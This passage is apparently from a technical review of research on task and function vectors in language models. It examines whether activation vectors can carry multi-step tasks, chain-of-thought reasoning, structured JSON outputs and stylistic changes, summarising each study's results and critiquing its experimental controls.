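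They tuned the function vector for this setting by summing 35 heads instead of ten, adding the result at three layers and inserting dummy pairs of zeros into the prompts. They compared it with a method that computes a separate vector for each layer from that layer's average head outputs:

$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar a_{\ell j}$$

The 96 weights $\omega_{\ell j}$ come from gradient descent on the prediction error, while the model's own weights stay frozen.

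The function vector helped somewhat on linear functions but did not generalise well across the three classes. The learned weighting kept the error close to its level at the training limit, even when the researchers trained the weights on prompts only 25% to 37% longer than that limit. They plotted the errors as curves but give figures for a related measure, the KL divergence between the final hidden states on the longest prompts and those of the unmodified model at the training limit. A divergence of zero means the two distributions are identical.

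| Method | Linear | Sparse linear | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1.098 | 1.110 | 0.103 |
| Function vector | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.223 |
| Learned weighting (56, 56 and 126 demonstrations) | 0.532 | 0.260 | 0.016 |
| Learned weighting (101, 101 and 201 demonstrations) | 0.300 | 0.096 | 0.038 |

The function vector removes 41% of the divergence on linear functions and 48% on sparse ones, but more than doubles it on neural networks. The learned weighting reduces the divergence in all three cases. This measure gives little information about individual answers because it compares only the main direction of variation in the hidden states. A model that matched each prompt with the wrong function could still produce the right overall spread.

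Because the demonstrations stay in the prompt, the learned vectors may only repair the damage from the untrained positions, without encoding *w*. Saglam and colleagues argue that the vectors help because they encode the task, noting that LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, brought no notable improvement with about 196,000 trainable parameters. But this shows only that the vectors do something LoRA did not. Inserting one function's vectors into a prompt for another would be a more direct test, because the model's answers would show which function's weights it used.

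The method is also less compact than a function vector, since it needs 12 vectors instead of one. On word tasks in GPT-J, it reached a zero-shot accuracy of 53.5% for English to French, compared with 23.4% for the function vector, and 16.0% for naming an athlete's sport, compared with 2.7%. But the team trained a separate set of head weights for each of these tasks, so the weights themselves can store information about the task.

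### Rules that no single demonstration reveals

The single demonstration "France → Paris" is almost enough to identify the task. But a model has to combine several demonstrations to work out the rule in an invented prompt that sorts words into two groups, such as "apple → A, hammer → B, pear → A, saw → B, plum →". The first demonstration doesn't show which label tools get, or whether "A" stands for fruit, food or words that begin with a vowel.

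*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) finds no "global task vector" for categorisation tasks, where the rule depends on several demonstrations. To look for one, the researchers averaged the task vectors from many prompts for the same task. When a global vector exists, inserting it into a prompt with dummy inputs gives zero-shot performance comparable to that of demonstrations.

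They did find task information elsewhere. Information from each demonstration first collects at the position of that demonstration's answer, in what they call a local task vector. In some tasks, the local vectors converge in later layers to form the global vector, but in categorisation tasks they don't. The local vectors encode an abstraction of the rule drawn from the demonstrations, as well as the label.

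In the invented prompt, the model could answer without a global vector. The last token could attend mainly to the answers after "apple" and "pear", whose inputs resemble "plum", and copy their label. The hidden state at that token would then depend on the query, and transplanting it to "chisel →" would carry over the wrong label. The paper's finding is compatible with this mechanism but doesn't establish it.

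Pan and colleagues' abstract prompts are categorisation tasks of this kind, because the model needs at least one demonstration for each label. If the finding carries over, even a large model that handles abstract labels well should have no function vector for them. A fair test would have to use the same symbol for each class in every prompt used to build the vector. If "0" means "positive" in half the prompts and "negative" in the other half, averaging removes the information the vector should carry.

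### How the demonstrations add up

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* seems at first to contradict this, because it finds that a prompt's function vector is close to a weighted sum of one vector per demonstration. This sum explains at least 87.5% of the variance on average for prompts with three, five and ten demonstrations. A preliminary check on two tasks with 20 demonstrations gave similar results.

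The sum remained a good approximation when the researchers stopped the demonstrations from attending to one another, but the weights changed. To find out what determines each demonstration's weight, the researchers used prompts in which about two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous. For instance, "cut → cut" fits both copying and the past tense, while "walk → walked" fits only the past tense.

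In one past-tense test, three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous. When the demonstrations could not attend to one another, these three received 32% of the function-vector heads' attention to the demonstrations, close to the 30% they would get from an even split. In the intact model, they received 61%. In prompts without ambiguity, position mattered more, and later demonstrations got more attention. This bias was weaker when demonstrations could attend to earlier ones.

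Earlier demonstrations could improve the vector in two ways. They could change how much attention each demonstration receives, which depends on the match between the last token's query vector and the demonstration's key vector. Or they could change the content that the heads copy, which is in the value vectors. The team tested all four combinations, taking the queries and keys (*QK*) and the values (*V*) from either the isolated run (0) or the intact run (1). Let *F*(*QK*, *V*) be the accuracy after inserting the resulting function vector. The average contribution of the queries and keys is then

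$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

with a corresponding formula for the values. The contribution of the queries and keys was usually larger and more consistently positive. Earlier demonstrations thus help mainly by directing attention to the informative ones.

Most of the main results come from Gemma 2 2B, and the tasks are simple mappings between words or characters. For such tasks, near-additivity is what we'd expect if the model chooses from a fixed list of known tasks. If the demonstrations *D* are independent once the task *t* and the inputs are given, Bayes' rule gives

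$$\log P(t \mid D) = \log P(t) + \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, t) + C$$

where *C* is the same for every task. Each demonstration adds one term. "Cut → cut" adds the same amount to copying and to the past tense, so it doesn't help to separate them, while "walk → walked" rules out copying. The paper's own theoretical model also assumes a discrete set of tasks. Under that assumption, the function vector is a sum of contributions from the demonstrations, with more weight on informative ones, and doesn't depend on the query.

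### Do the two findings conflict?

Both papers trace the task information to individual demonstrations, but they differ on whether it is then combined into one vector. Both can be right, since they studied different tasks. The model already knows capitals and past tenses, and even the ambiguous prompts contain demonstrations that identify the task on their own, whereas no single demonstration does so in a categorisation task.

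But it would be too quick to conclude that adding up contributions works only for known tasks. Take the linear rule with weights *w* = (2, −1). The demonstration (1, 0) → 2 reveals the first weight, and (0, 1) → −1 reveals the second. Multiplying each input by its answer and adding the results gives

$$2\,(1, 0) + (-1)\,(0, 1) = (2, -1) = w$$

The rule appears only when the products from the two demonstrations are added together. With random inputs, the average of such products only approximates *w*, and the approximation improves with more demonstrations. The same sum of products appears in the linear-transformer theory that Dong and colleagues discuss.

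The obstacle in categorisation may therefore be the same as with the secret code. A vector could hold both "fruit gets A" and "tools get B", but a later layer would have to find the query's group in the vector and return its label. If ordinary training doesn't produce such a layer, an auxiliary loss might. Yang and colleagues tried their loss on strings generated by automata with up to 20 states, which is too many for one short string to reveal all the transitions. Transplants improved substantially. But the training strings came from only 100 automata, so the model may have learned to recognise individual automata instead of inferring their rules.

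Testing a familiar rule that takes several demonstrations to identify would help separate the explanations. One example is picking the alphabetically first word from a pair. "Pear, apple → apple" also fits "pick the last word", and "ant, bee → ant" also fits "pick the first word", but of these three rules, only the alphabetical one fits both demonstrations. A model that performs this task reliably should still lack a function vector for it if the difficulty comes from combining demonstrations, but the function vector should work if the difficulty comes from the unfamiliar mapping from groups to labels.

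## Can one vector carry a task with two steps?

A task can also be hard to capture because it chains two familiar rules. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might have to pick the last country and then name its capital. It answers "Paris" without writing anything in between, so it has to complete both steps inside its layers, and a function vector has to convey both at once. "Multi-step" can also describe a word problem that a model solves in writing, where it can read each intermediate result back from its own text. That text can supply much of what a function vector would otherwise have to convey.

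### Picking the last item, then changing it

Todd and colleagues built eight tasks in which the model takes the last item of a list and transforms it. They extracted a function vector directly from each task's demonstrations and compared the model's zero-shot accuracy with the vector to its ten-shot accuracy without it. These scores include queries that the model gets wrong with demonstrations, which their main results exclude. Each cell gives the ten-shot accuracy, then the accuracy with the vector.

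| What to do with the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 89% / 18% | 96% / 22% | 98% / 93% |
| Capital city | 32% / 15% | 86% / 73% | 81% / 91% |
| Translate into French | 45% / 16% | 75% / 32% | 84% / 13% |
| Plural | 90% / 28% | 89% / 43% | 98% / 69% |
| Antonym | 25% / 2% | 53% / 26% | 67% / 43% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% / 64% | 94% / 63% | 99% / 93% |
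| Give its first letter as a capital | 75% / 76% | 85% / 89% | 67% / 60% |
| Name the product's company | 35% / 30% | 47% / 44% | 49% / 34% |

A compact vector can carry some tasks with two steps. In the largest Llama 2, the past-tense vector works almost as well as demonstrations, and the capitals vector works better than demonstrations. Even GPT-J's vector matches demonstrations on the first-letter task, which arguably has three steps. But vectors for some other tasks still fall short of demonstrations in the largest model, and for French the gap widens with each model, from 29 points to 43 to 71.

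The past-tense jump from 22% to 93% is hard to explain because size isn't the only difference between the two Llama models. Both were trained on the same amount of text, but the larger one's vector sums 100 heads instead of 50.

For GPT-J, we can estimate how much of the shortfall comes from chaining, because Todd and colleagues also tested six of the transformations on single words. The single-word scores leave out queries that the model gets wrong with demonstrations, so the nearest equivalent for lists is the vector's accuracy divided by the ten-shot accuracy.

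| Transformation in GPT-J | Single word | Last item of a list |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalising | 70.5% | 70% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 20% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 36% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 31% |
| Capital city | 83.2% | 47% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 8% |

Adding the list made almost no difference for capitalising and the past tense. GPT-J's past-tense vector was already weak on single words, so its 18% on lists is not evidence against two-step vectors. The drops are largest for antonyms and capitals, but GPT-J got only 25% and 32% of those lists right with demonstrations, so the vectors had little to capture. The plural is the clearest case of chaining lowering accuracy, since GPT-J does that list task well.

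The last item is probably also the easiest to pick. It comes right before the model's answer, so a vector that conveyed only "name the capital" might lead the model to use the nearest country anyway. Inserting the single-word capitals vector into the list prompts would be a useful control. If it scored as well as the list vector, there would be no reason to think that the list vector carries two steps. Asking for the first item would be a stricter test, because the model would have to skip four nearer countries.

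Todd and colleagues also built vectors for these tasks by adding and subtracting simpler ones. The combined vectors sometimes did better than those extracted directly. For capitals in GPT-J, for example, the combined vector scored 60%, compared with 15% for the extracted one.

### Why translation stays hard

Chaining may have little to do with the French result. Todd and colleagues' single-word French vector was already weak in the largest Llama 2, so we would expect the list version to be weak too.

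Scoring might explain some of the 71-point gap between the vector and the demonstrations, but hardly all of it. As with single words, a synonym of the expected translation gets no credit. The demonstrations score 84% under the same rule, so scoring would contribute to the gap only if they steered the model towards the expected synonym more than the vector does. Ten translations from the same dictionary might do this to some extent. First-token scoring can also inflate scores, because many French words begin with the same letters as their English equivalents.

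Alternatively, the vector may convey "French" but not which word to translate. In running text, GPT-J sometimes kept writing in French after translating the target word. With a list, such a vector could make the model translate everything from the beginning, so the first token would belong to the wrong word. Checking which list items the wrong answers match would test this.

### When the two instructions arrive

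In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how models with 3 to 8 billion parameters organise 15 two-step tasks. One task is to find the opposite of a word and capitalise it, as in "fast → Slow". The prompts contained five demonstrations and never showed the intermediate answer "slow".

In their first experiment, they blocked all attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer onwards. The model failed when the block began early, tended to answer "slow" when it began at certain intermediate layers, and answered "Slow" when it began late. By those intermediate layers, the model had picked up the instruction to find the opposite but not the one to capitalise.

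This timing is a problem for any method that copies a hidden state from one layer. Suppose the first instruction reaches the last token at layer 12 and the second at layer 18 (both numbers are invented). A copy from layer 12 lacks the second instruction, while one from layer 18 may have both. But by layer 18 the model may already have found the opposite of the word in the source prompt, and the copy could contain that opposite too.

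In a second experiment, the team averaged the last token's hidden state over 100 two-step prompts and inserted the average into zero-shot prompts for each step. Their measure is the same as recovery, taken at the best layer for each step. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged by task type.

| Type of task | Tasks | Recovery, first step | Recovery, second step |
|---|---|---|---|
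| Recall a word or fact, then change its case | 5 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Recall a word or fact, then translate it | 4 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Pick an item, then transform it | 6 | 0.31 | 0.98 |

Yang and colleagues report an average of 0.66 over six representative tasks, and the average over all 15 is 0.60. They conclude that two-step prompts produce a distinct, reusable vector for each step. They did not test whether one vector can carry both steps, because they never inserted the averaged vectors into the two-step task itself.

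A vector that carried both steps would fail many of the single-step tests. Given "fast", it should produce "Slow", but the first-step test expects "slow" and the second-step test expects "Fast". The 0.93 in the first row therefore shows that, at some layer, the hidden state carries the first step without the second.

The last row is harder to interpret. Suppose the task is to name the capital of the last country in a list. The second-step test gives the model a single country, which is also the last item of a one-item list, so the model would pass with a whole-task vector. The first-step test gives it a list ending in France, and the correct answer is "France", but with a whole-task vector the model would answer "Paris" and fail. A whole-task vector should therefore produce low recovery on the first step and high recovery on the second, but so would a vector that conveyed only "name the capital".

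Recovery for translation was low overall, but it depended on the first step. It was 0.39 into French and 0.45 into Spanish when the first step was finding an antonym, but only 0.02 and 0.01 when the first step was naming a landmark's country. The test words came from a general bilingual vocabulary in both cases, and an instruction to name a landmark's country in French doesn't apply to a word like "dog". The near-zero figures may reflect this mismatch more than any difficulty in conveying "French".

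Function vectors could in principle avoid the timing problem, because they sum head outputs from several layers and add the result at one early layer, which would make both instructions available from the start. This works only if the chosen heads carry both instructions, and Todd and colleagues chose their heads using mostly one-step tasks. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the chosen heads do not include the late heads that supply the extra one in off-by-one sums ("1+1=3"). Ye and colleagues suggest that such late heads are a variant of the function-vector mechanism that models use only when late layers have to perform a late step.

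They also transplanted this second step by itself. In Gemma 2 9B, they took the outputs of nine heads on off-by-one prompts and added them at the final equals sign of prompts like "2=2, 3=", which the model normally continues with "3". Together, the outputs shifted the model's preference from each digit to the next one up. One head promoted the next digit, another suppressed the original digit, and a third promoted all larger digits. The outputs also changed to match demonstrations that were off by two or by a negative number.

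A sum of head outputs can therefore carry the second step of a two-step task, although Ye and colleagues measured changes in the digits' scores rather than accuracy. The sum did not have to convey addition, because models add by default when given "3+3=". This makes off-by-one addition easier to capture than a task whose demonstrations must specify both steps.

### Two-hop facts and other chains

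A two-hop question links two facts, such as a film's director and the director's year of birth. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested 18 chained tasks, including two-hop questions, finding an antonym and then translating it into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and then doubling the result. Each prompt had ten demonstrations that showed only the input and the final answer.

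Models often failed to chain two steps even when they could do each one separately. In Llama 3 3B, this happened on 20% to 100% of such examples, depending on the task. On four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), but it did not improve between 70 and 405 billion. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, failed on 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that answers directly.

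A fair transplant test would therefore have to use examples where the model succeeds at the whole chain from demonstrations, not only at each step separately.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then decoded the hidden states of Llama 3 3B at each layer, looking for the intermediate answer in examples that the model got right. When the task was to give a word's antonym in Spanish, the English antonym showed up clearly before the Spanish one. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, there was no sign of the director before the year. Results differed even between similar tasks. When the model had to add 10 or 100 to a number and then double the sum, whether the sum appeared before the final answer depended on which number was added.

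The intermediate answer tended to be missing in tasks where a roughly constant shift turned the model's initial vector for the input into the vector it uses to score the answer. Across tasks, the quality of this fit explained about 65% of the variation in how strongly the intermediate answer appeared. The researchers infer that models compute some chains without going through the middle step. A missing signal doesn't prove this, because the decoding method detects only information in the form the model uses for its output words. However, a second decoding method gave similar results.

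If they are right, the model does some tasks described as having two steps in only one, and these should be easier to capture in a vector. A vector for "film to director's year of birth" would need only one instruction, while a vector for "antonym in Spanish" would need two, possibly at different depths. Adding 100 and doubling would allow a clean comparison, because the intermediate number appears in some examples and not in others. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not transplant task vectors, and none of the other experiments described here inserted a vector into a two-hop factual question and scored the final answer.

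### Vectors for written-out reasoning

Researchers have also tried vectors on problems that models solve in writing, known as chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Vectors*, ran a model on questions with and without a written solution before the answer. They recorded the hidden states at the answer's tokens *A* and took the average difference at a given layer:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \big( h_\ell^{\text{with solution}}(a) - h_\ell^{\text{without}}(a) \big)$$

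They averaged this over up to 3,000 problems and added the average to the hidden state at every step while the model wrote its solution to a new problem. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on school-level word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro).

The vectors raised average accuracy by 2.4 points in one model and 1.1 in the other. These gains depended heavily on the layer, and accuracy averaged over all layers was below the baseline. Vectors worked best in the early and late layers and worst in the middle, whereas for one-word tasks the middle layers usually work well. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a middle stage of reasoning in which hidden states vary too much from problem to problem for an average to help. They got more stable results by training a vector to imitate the effect of a written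 solution, but training can create a vector that the model would not form on its own.

These gains can't be compared with recovery on one-word tasks because the vector was not replacing missing instructions. The baseline prompt already included the instruction to "think step by step". The researchers also measured the difference at the answer, after the solution was complete, but added it while the model was still working. The vector may therefore convey something about having a solution rather than how to find one.

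An earlier paper, *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Language Models* (2024), used about 300 questions to build a vector from the difference between prompts that asked for step-by-step thinking and prompts that asked for an immediate answer. Such a vector conveys a way of answering, which is a single instruction no matter how many steps the problem has. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors for different types of logical reasoning also improved results on GSM8K, but notes that GSM8K doesn't isolate any one type.

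Some of these gains may come from the vector getting the model to start on problems it could already solve. That is the simplest explanation for one example in *Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection* (2026), which asks for the total cost of six erasers and eight pencils. Without the vector, the model repeated the fragment ".Highlight" 502 times instead of attempting the problem. With the vector, it worked out 6 × 2 = 12 and 8 × 3 = 24, added them and answered 36. To find out how common this is, researchers would need to separate the baseline's wrong solutions from the cases where it produced no solution.

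## Can one vector carry a long or structured output?

Most of the scores reported so far measure one-word outputs, and often only the first token. A sentence or a table takes many tokens, which the model generates one at a time while attending to the prompt and its own earlier output. A task vector inserted only at the arrow can still affect later tokens, because attention heads above the insertion layer can attend to the altered activations there. But those activations may not contain enough information to finish the task.

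### Three thousand tasks from an instruction dataset

In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) tested task vectors on 3,096 tasks, compared with about forty in Todd and colleagues' work. They started from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with sample inputs and outputs that an OpenAI model wrote. A Qwen model selected the instructions that allow at least 30 different inputs and have checkable answers. Two Qwen models then wrote at least 30 new input-output pairs for each.

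The researchers ran ten trials per task. In each, they took a task vector from a prompt with six demonstrations and a dummy query and inserted it into a zero-shot prompt. They used layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen-3-8B, where the vectors worked best on average. An earlier version of the paper, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), covered only Llama. Since many of the tasks have no single right answer, a language model gave each output separate scores from 0 to 10 for format and correctness.

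Even at the best layer, the average correctness of Llama's outputs with the vector stayed below 3 out of 10. The researchers conclude that task vectors work well on only a small subset of the tasks. They give these examples from Llama, the first three as successes and the last two as failures:

| Task | Input | Output with the vector | Output with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into French | The novel explores the complexities of human relationships in a dystopian future. | Ce livre explore les complexités des relations humaines dans un futur dystopique. | The same, but with "Le roman" for "Ce livre" |
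| Put into the imperative | It's crucial to save water. | Save water. | Save water. |
| Label the topic | World Cup football results | Sports | Sports |
| Categorise each item | Banana, Pen, Shark | The list repeated in different orders | Banana: Fruit, Pen: Writing Instrument, Shark: Animal |
| Tag parts of speech | We love to travel in the summer. | The sentence repeated | We (pronoun) love (verb) to (adverb) … |

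Qwen succeeds on tasks such as changing a text's point of view and turning a statement into a question, but fails on tasks such as sorting lists, classifying several items and matching things to their attributes. Tikhonov and colleagues describe the successes as single-step transformations and the failures as compositional. But they don't report how many tasks of each kind succeed or fail, so this pattern rests on examples they chose.

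The grading seems reasonably reliable. One person independently graded 50 outputs, and agreement with the model's grades, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.85 for correctness and 0.87 for format (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the reference answers also came from language models, and few-shot answers can contain mistakes, such as treating "to" as an adverb in the last row of the table.

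With the vector, format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the model may encode that it should choose from a set of classes without encoding what each class stands for. This would fit the earlier finding that a sentiment vector decodes to "positive" and "negative" but rarely produces the right label. But the gap is weak evidence, because the grading instructions give a wrong label a high format score, while a correct answer will nearly always have the right format too. Format scores would therefore tend to be higher with any method. A larger gap with the vector than with demonstrations would be more informative, but the paper shows the scores only as histograms.

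### Failures that start with a copied word

In both failures in the table, the correct answer begins with a word from the input. "Banana: Fruit" starts with "Banana", and "We (pronoun)" starts with "We". So at the arrow, the model must first copy a word, and a vector that conveyed only this step would make it write "Banana". The output would then look like the start of a copied list, and the model might well continue with "Pen" and "Shark".

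In the three successes, by contrast, the first word shows what the task is. "Ce" is French, "Save" is an imperative and "Sports" is a label. Success may therefore depend on how much of the task the first word reveals, rather than on how many steps the task has.

A simpler possible explanation for these two failures is that the vector had no effect, since Llama also repeated the input without a vector. Putting the tag before the word, as in "pronoun: We, verb: love", would distinguish the two explanations. A vector that conveys the next step should then make the model begin with "pronoun", while a vector with no effect would leave it repeating the sentence.

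### Turning a car description into JSON

To find out why single vectors fail, Tikhonov and colleagues built a task with clearly separate parts. The input is an advertisement for a car, which mentions its colour, location and model along with details such as the engine and the price. The output is a short record in JSON, a standard format for structured data:

`{"color":"gray","city":"Vancouver","model":"AMG GT"}`

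The keys "color", "city" and "model" are the same in every record, but the values change from car to car. Seven demonstrations show which keys to use and in what order. Each part of the task has its own place in the output, whereas in "fast → Slow" a single word reflects two operations.

The researchers compared three conditions on 100 pairs of few-shot prompts and new advertisements: no intervention, a single task vector inserted at the arrow, and a different vector inserted just before each key and value. They call the vectors in the third condition sub-task vectors, and took each one from the same place in the last demonstration's record. For example, the vector for the colour value came from the `":"` token after "color". The table gives the average probability of the correct token.

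| Token to predict | No vector | Single vector at the arrow | Sub-task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Colour value | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Key "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| City value | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Key "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Model value | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The model must have been given the correct record up to each of these tokens, since without a vector it would almost never have written "color" or "city" itself. With "city" already in the record, the model could work out from the text what belongs next, which explains why the city value has a probability of 0.54 with no vector. The single vector added practically nothing to this.

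The results for values are better evidence for sub-task vectors than the results for keys. The key "color" is the next word in both the demonstration and the new record, so a copied hidden state could simply contain that word. In the published example for values, however, the state was copied from just before "green" and made the model write "gray", the colour of the new car. It must therefore have conveyed something like "give the colour", or at least the kind of answer to give. It may have conveyed only the kind of answer, because the key "color" was already in the text. Without the vector, the model may have been predicting a colour code, which is common in JSON, and the vector may have indicated an ordinary colour word instead.

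Sub-task vectors also don't make the whole record easy to produce. Multiplying the six probabilities gives a rough estimate of the chance of getting every key and value started correctly:

$$0.81 \times 0.61 \times 0.74 \times 0.93 \times 0.42 \times 0.83 \approx 0.12$$

This treats the six predictions as independent and ignores punctuation. The paper doesn't give the corresponding probabilities for prompts with demonstrations, so recovery can't be calculated. The representation is also not compact, since a record with twenty fields would need forty vectors.

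### Was the vector wrong, or only too early?

The JSON comparison changes both where the vectors come from and when they are inserted. The researchers insert each sub-task vector right before the token they measure. They insert the single vector only once, up to a dozen tokens earlier. Inserting the arrow's vector again at every step would show whether its content or its timing explains the result, but the 100-pair experiment doesn't include this control.

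Tikhonov and colleagues published a more detailed test for one car that comes close. At each of the 16 steps in writing the record, they tried replacing the current token's hidden state with each state from the last demonstration's record, including the arrow's. The arrow's state never produced the right token, not even the opening `{"` that follows the arrow. Without any replacement, the model got ten of the 16 tokens right. States from the matching positions corrected four of the other six.

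However, the arrow's state also failed on the ten tokens that the model gets right by itself, so replacing a state must itself cause some errors. After writing "V", for example, the model needs the information that it is in the middle of "Vancouver", and every replacement at this point made it fail. A fairer control would add the arrow's vector to the existing state, as Todd and colleagues do with function vectors.

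In the one example tested in detail, a state worked in another position only when the next step was the same. After "color", the next token is `":"`, and the states at "color", "city" and "model" in the demonstration all produced it. But the states at the three `":"` tokens weren't interchangeable. Only the first gave "gray", only the second gave the beginning of "Vancouver", and only the third gave the beginning of "AMG".

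In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran a control closer to the missing one, in six models. Their mixed tasks apply a different operation to each item. For example, "opponent, iDisk → ally, Apple" requires an antonym and then the company behind a product. They took a task vector from the colon before the answer, inserted it at a comma within the answer, and measured accuracy on the next item. They compared this with the accuracy they got using a vector from the matching comma in the few-shot prompt.

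| Model | Colon's vector at the comma | Matching comma's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

The colon's vector fails even when it is added right before the item, so timing can't be the whole problem. A vector that conveyed only "give the antonym" would fail this way, because it would make the model look for the opposite of "iDisk". The comma's vector is also limited, with accuracy of at most 1.6% on any items after the next one.

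This control also has a weakness, because a state taken from a colon may not work at a comma, whatever task it conveys. Li and colleagues found that colon states had some effect at other tokens in Qwen3, so the mismatch doesn't always stop them from working. Repeating the experiment on a list of three antonyms would test this directly, because the colon's vector would then hold the right instruction for every comma.

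Even the matching vectors gave lower accuracy than Li and colleagues got on single tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the information for a later item is spread over the colon and the comma. The state at the colon does seem to contain some information about what comes later. In Gemma 3 27B, the vectors for a single antonym, for three antonyms and for an antonym followed by something else form separate clusters, although all three make the model begin with an antonym. Different words in the demonstrations may account for some of this separation.

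### Long answers that work and short ones that don't

Li and colleagues tested tasks that repeat one operation, such as giving three antonyms, and tasks that combine different operations, such as giving an antonym, a capital and a translation. If length were the obstacle, both kinds should be equally hard to capture. The researchers inserted the vector once, at the colon, and tracked accuracy item by item. To separate failures of the vector from failures of the model, they used only queries that the model answered completely correctly with eight demonstrations.

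On some tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a whole list, the model continued correctly after the first word, but on the mixed tasks the vector supported only the first item. Longer answers were less accurate overall, and accuracy often declined from one item to the next. Function vectors gave the same pattern in Qwen3. In Gemma 3, Li and colleagues couldn't get function vectors to work even on simple tasks.

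Vectors can also fail on tasks with one-word answers, even though Llama-3-8B wrote a twelve-word French sentence with a single vector. In two of the 14 simple tasks, the model has to count the colours or fruits in a list of three words, as in "lime, newt, bunny → one". Demonstrations helped all three Gemma models, but vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a vector at one token may not be able to trigger.

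Todd and colleagues give two examples of longer text from GPT-J, with the function vector added at every step. In the first, the prompt said that the word "link" can be understood as a synonym for something. Without the vector, GPT-J continued in English with "connection" and "relation". Adding the English-to-French vector sometimes makes GPT-J continue in French well past the one word that the task called for, and here it wrote "'lien', et le mot 'lien' peut être compris comme un synonyme".

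The second example used the capitals vector on a prompt about the Netherlands. GPT-J named Amsterdam and then continued in ordinary English about other Dutch cities, although the vector was still present at every token. A constant vector evidently doesn't force the same kind of word at every step. Naming the capital is complete once the capital appears, whereas writing in French applies to every word.

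A long output may also need the vector less as it goes on. After "fall, everybody, intact → rise", the prompt contains a completed antonym, which works much like a demonstration for the next word. A few French words likewise make more French likely, with or without a vector. In both cases, the vector could be needed only to start the first item, with the text guiding the rest. A mixed task lacks this help, because "opponent" and "ally" give no clue that the next answer should be a company.

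To measure this effect, researchers could write the first correct answer into the prompt and let the model continue without the vector. If the model gave the other two antonyms nearly as often as with the vector, there would be little reason to think the vector itself supports long outputs. For the French continuation, they could stop adding the vector after the first French word.

### Changing the style of a whole text

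To change the tone of a text, researchers often use a different kind of vector. Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou introduced in-context vectors in 2023. These are computed from pairs of texts, such as a negative review and a positive version of it. The vector captures a common direction in the differences between the model's hidden states on the two texts in each pair. The method adds this vector at every layer and token position, which is a much broader intervention than adding a function vector at one layer.

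Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) compared function vectors with in-context vectors in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, mainly using Llama 2-Chat 7B. Function vectors did better on all four word tasks: antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalisation. On capitalisation, the model scored 28.8% without a vector, 97.1% with the function vector and 66.5% with the best in-context vector. In-context vectors did better at removing toxic language and at turning negative reviews into positive text.

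The next table shows some results for these style tasks. Generation entropy measures how varied a text's two- and three-word sequences are, so it falls when the text becomes repetitive.

| | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic outputs | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Generation entropy | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |
| Positive outputs | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| Generation entropy | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |

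(The toxicity results are from Llama 2 7B without chat training. The function vector's score there varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points, so it isn't clearly worse than no vector.)

The in-context vectors in this table came from pairs in a question-and-answer format, which made the text noticeably less fluent. One output for the toxicity task repeated the phrase "However, the law". Brumley and colleagues excluded the most repetitive outputs from the accuracy scores. With the original method's format, the text was much more fluent, but the effect on style was somewhat weaker.

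Style tasks are also scored less strictly than word tasks. A classifier only checks whether the output is positive or non-toxic, so the output doesn't have to rewrite the input faithfully. Given a bad review of a car rental company, the model with the in-context vector praised the great deals and the friendly staff. That counts as a success, and a constant push towards positive words is enough to achieve it.

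These results suggest that an instruction can stay the same throughout an output and still lack a good function vector. "Be positive" applies to every word of a review, yet its function vector made positive text less likely. Brumley and colleagues propose that no small set of attention heads carries such behaviours. Their evidence is that the 20 most influential heads had little causal effect on the style tasks, and that function vectors worked best on tasks where these effects were large.

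But the method for finding the heads may hide the effect. It relies on shuffled prompts, and shuffling positive reviews leaves every output positive, so the shuffled prompt still demonstrates the style. Restoring a head's output from the correct prompts then changes little, even if that head normally conveys "be positive". If the measurement also covers only the first token of the answer, as Todd and colleagues' does, it misses most of a rewritten review. Replacing the shuffled outputs with neutral ones would be a better test for style.

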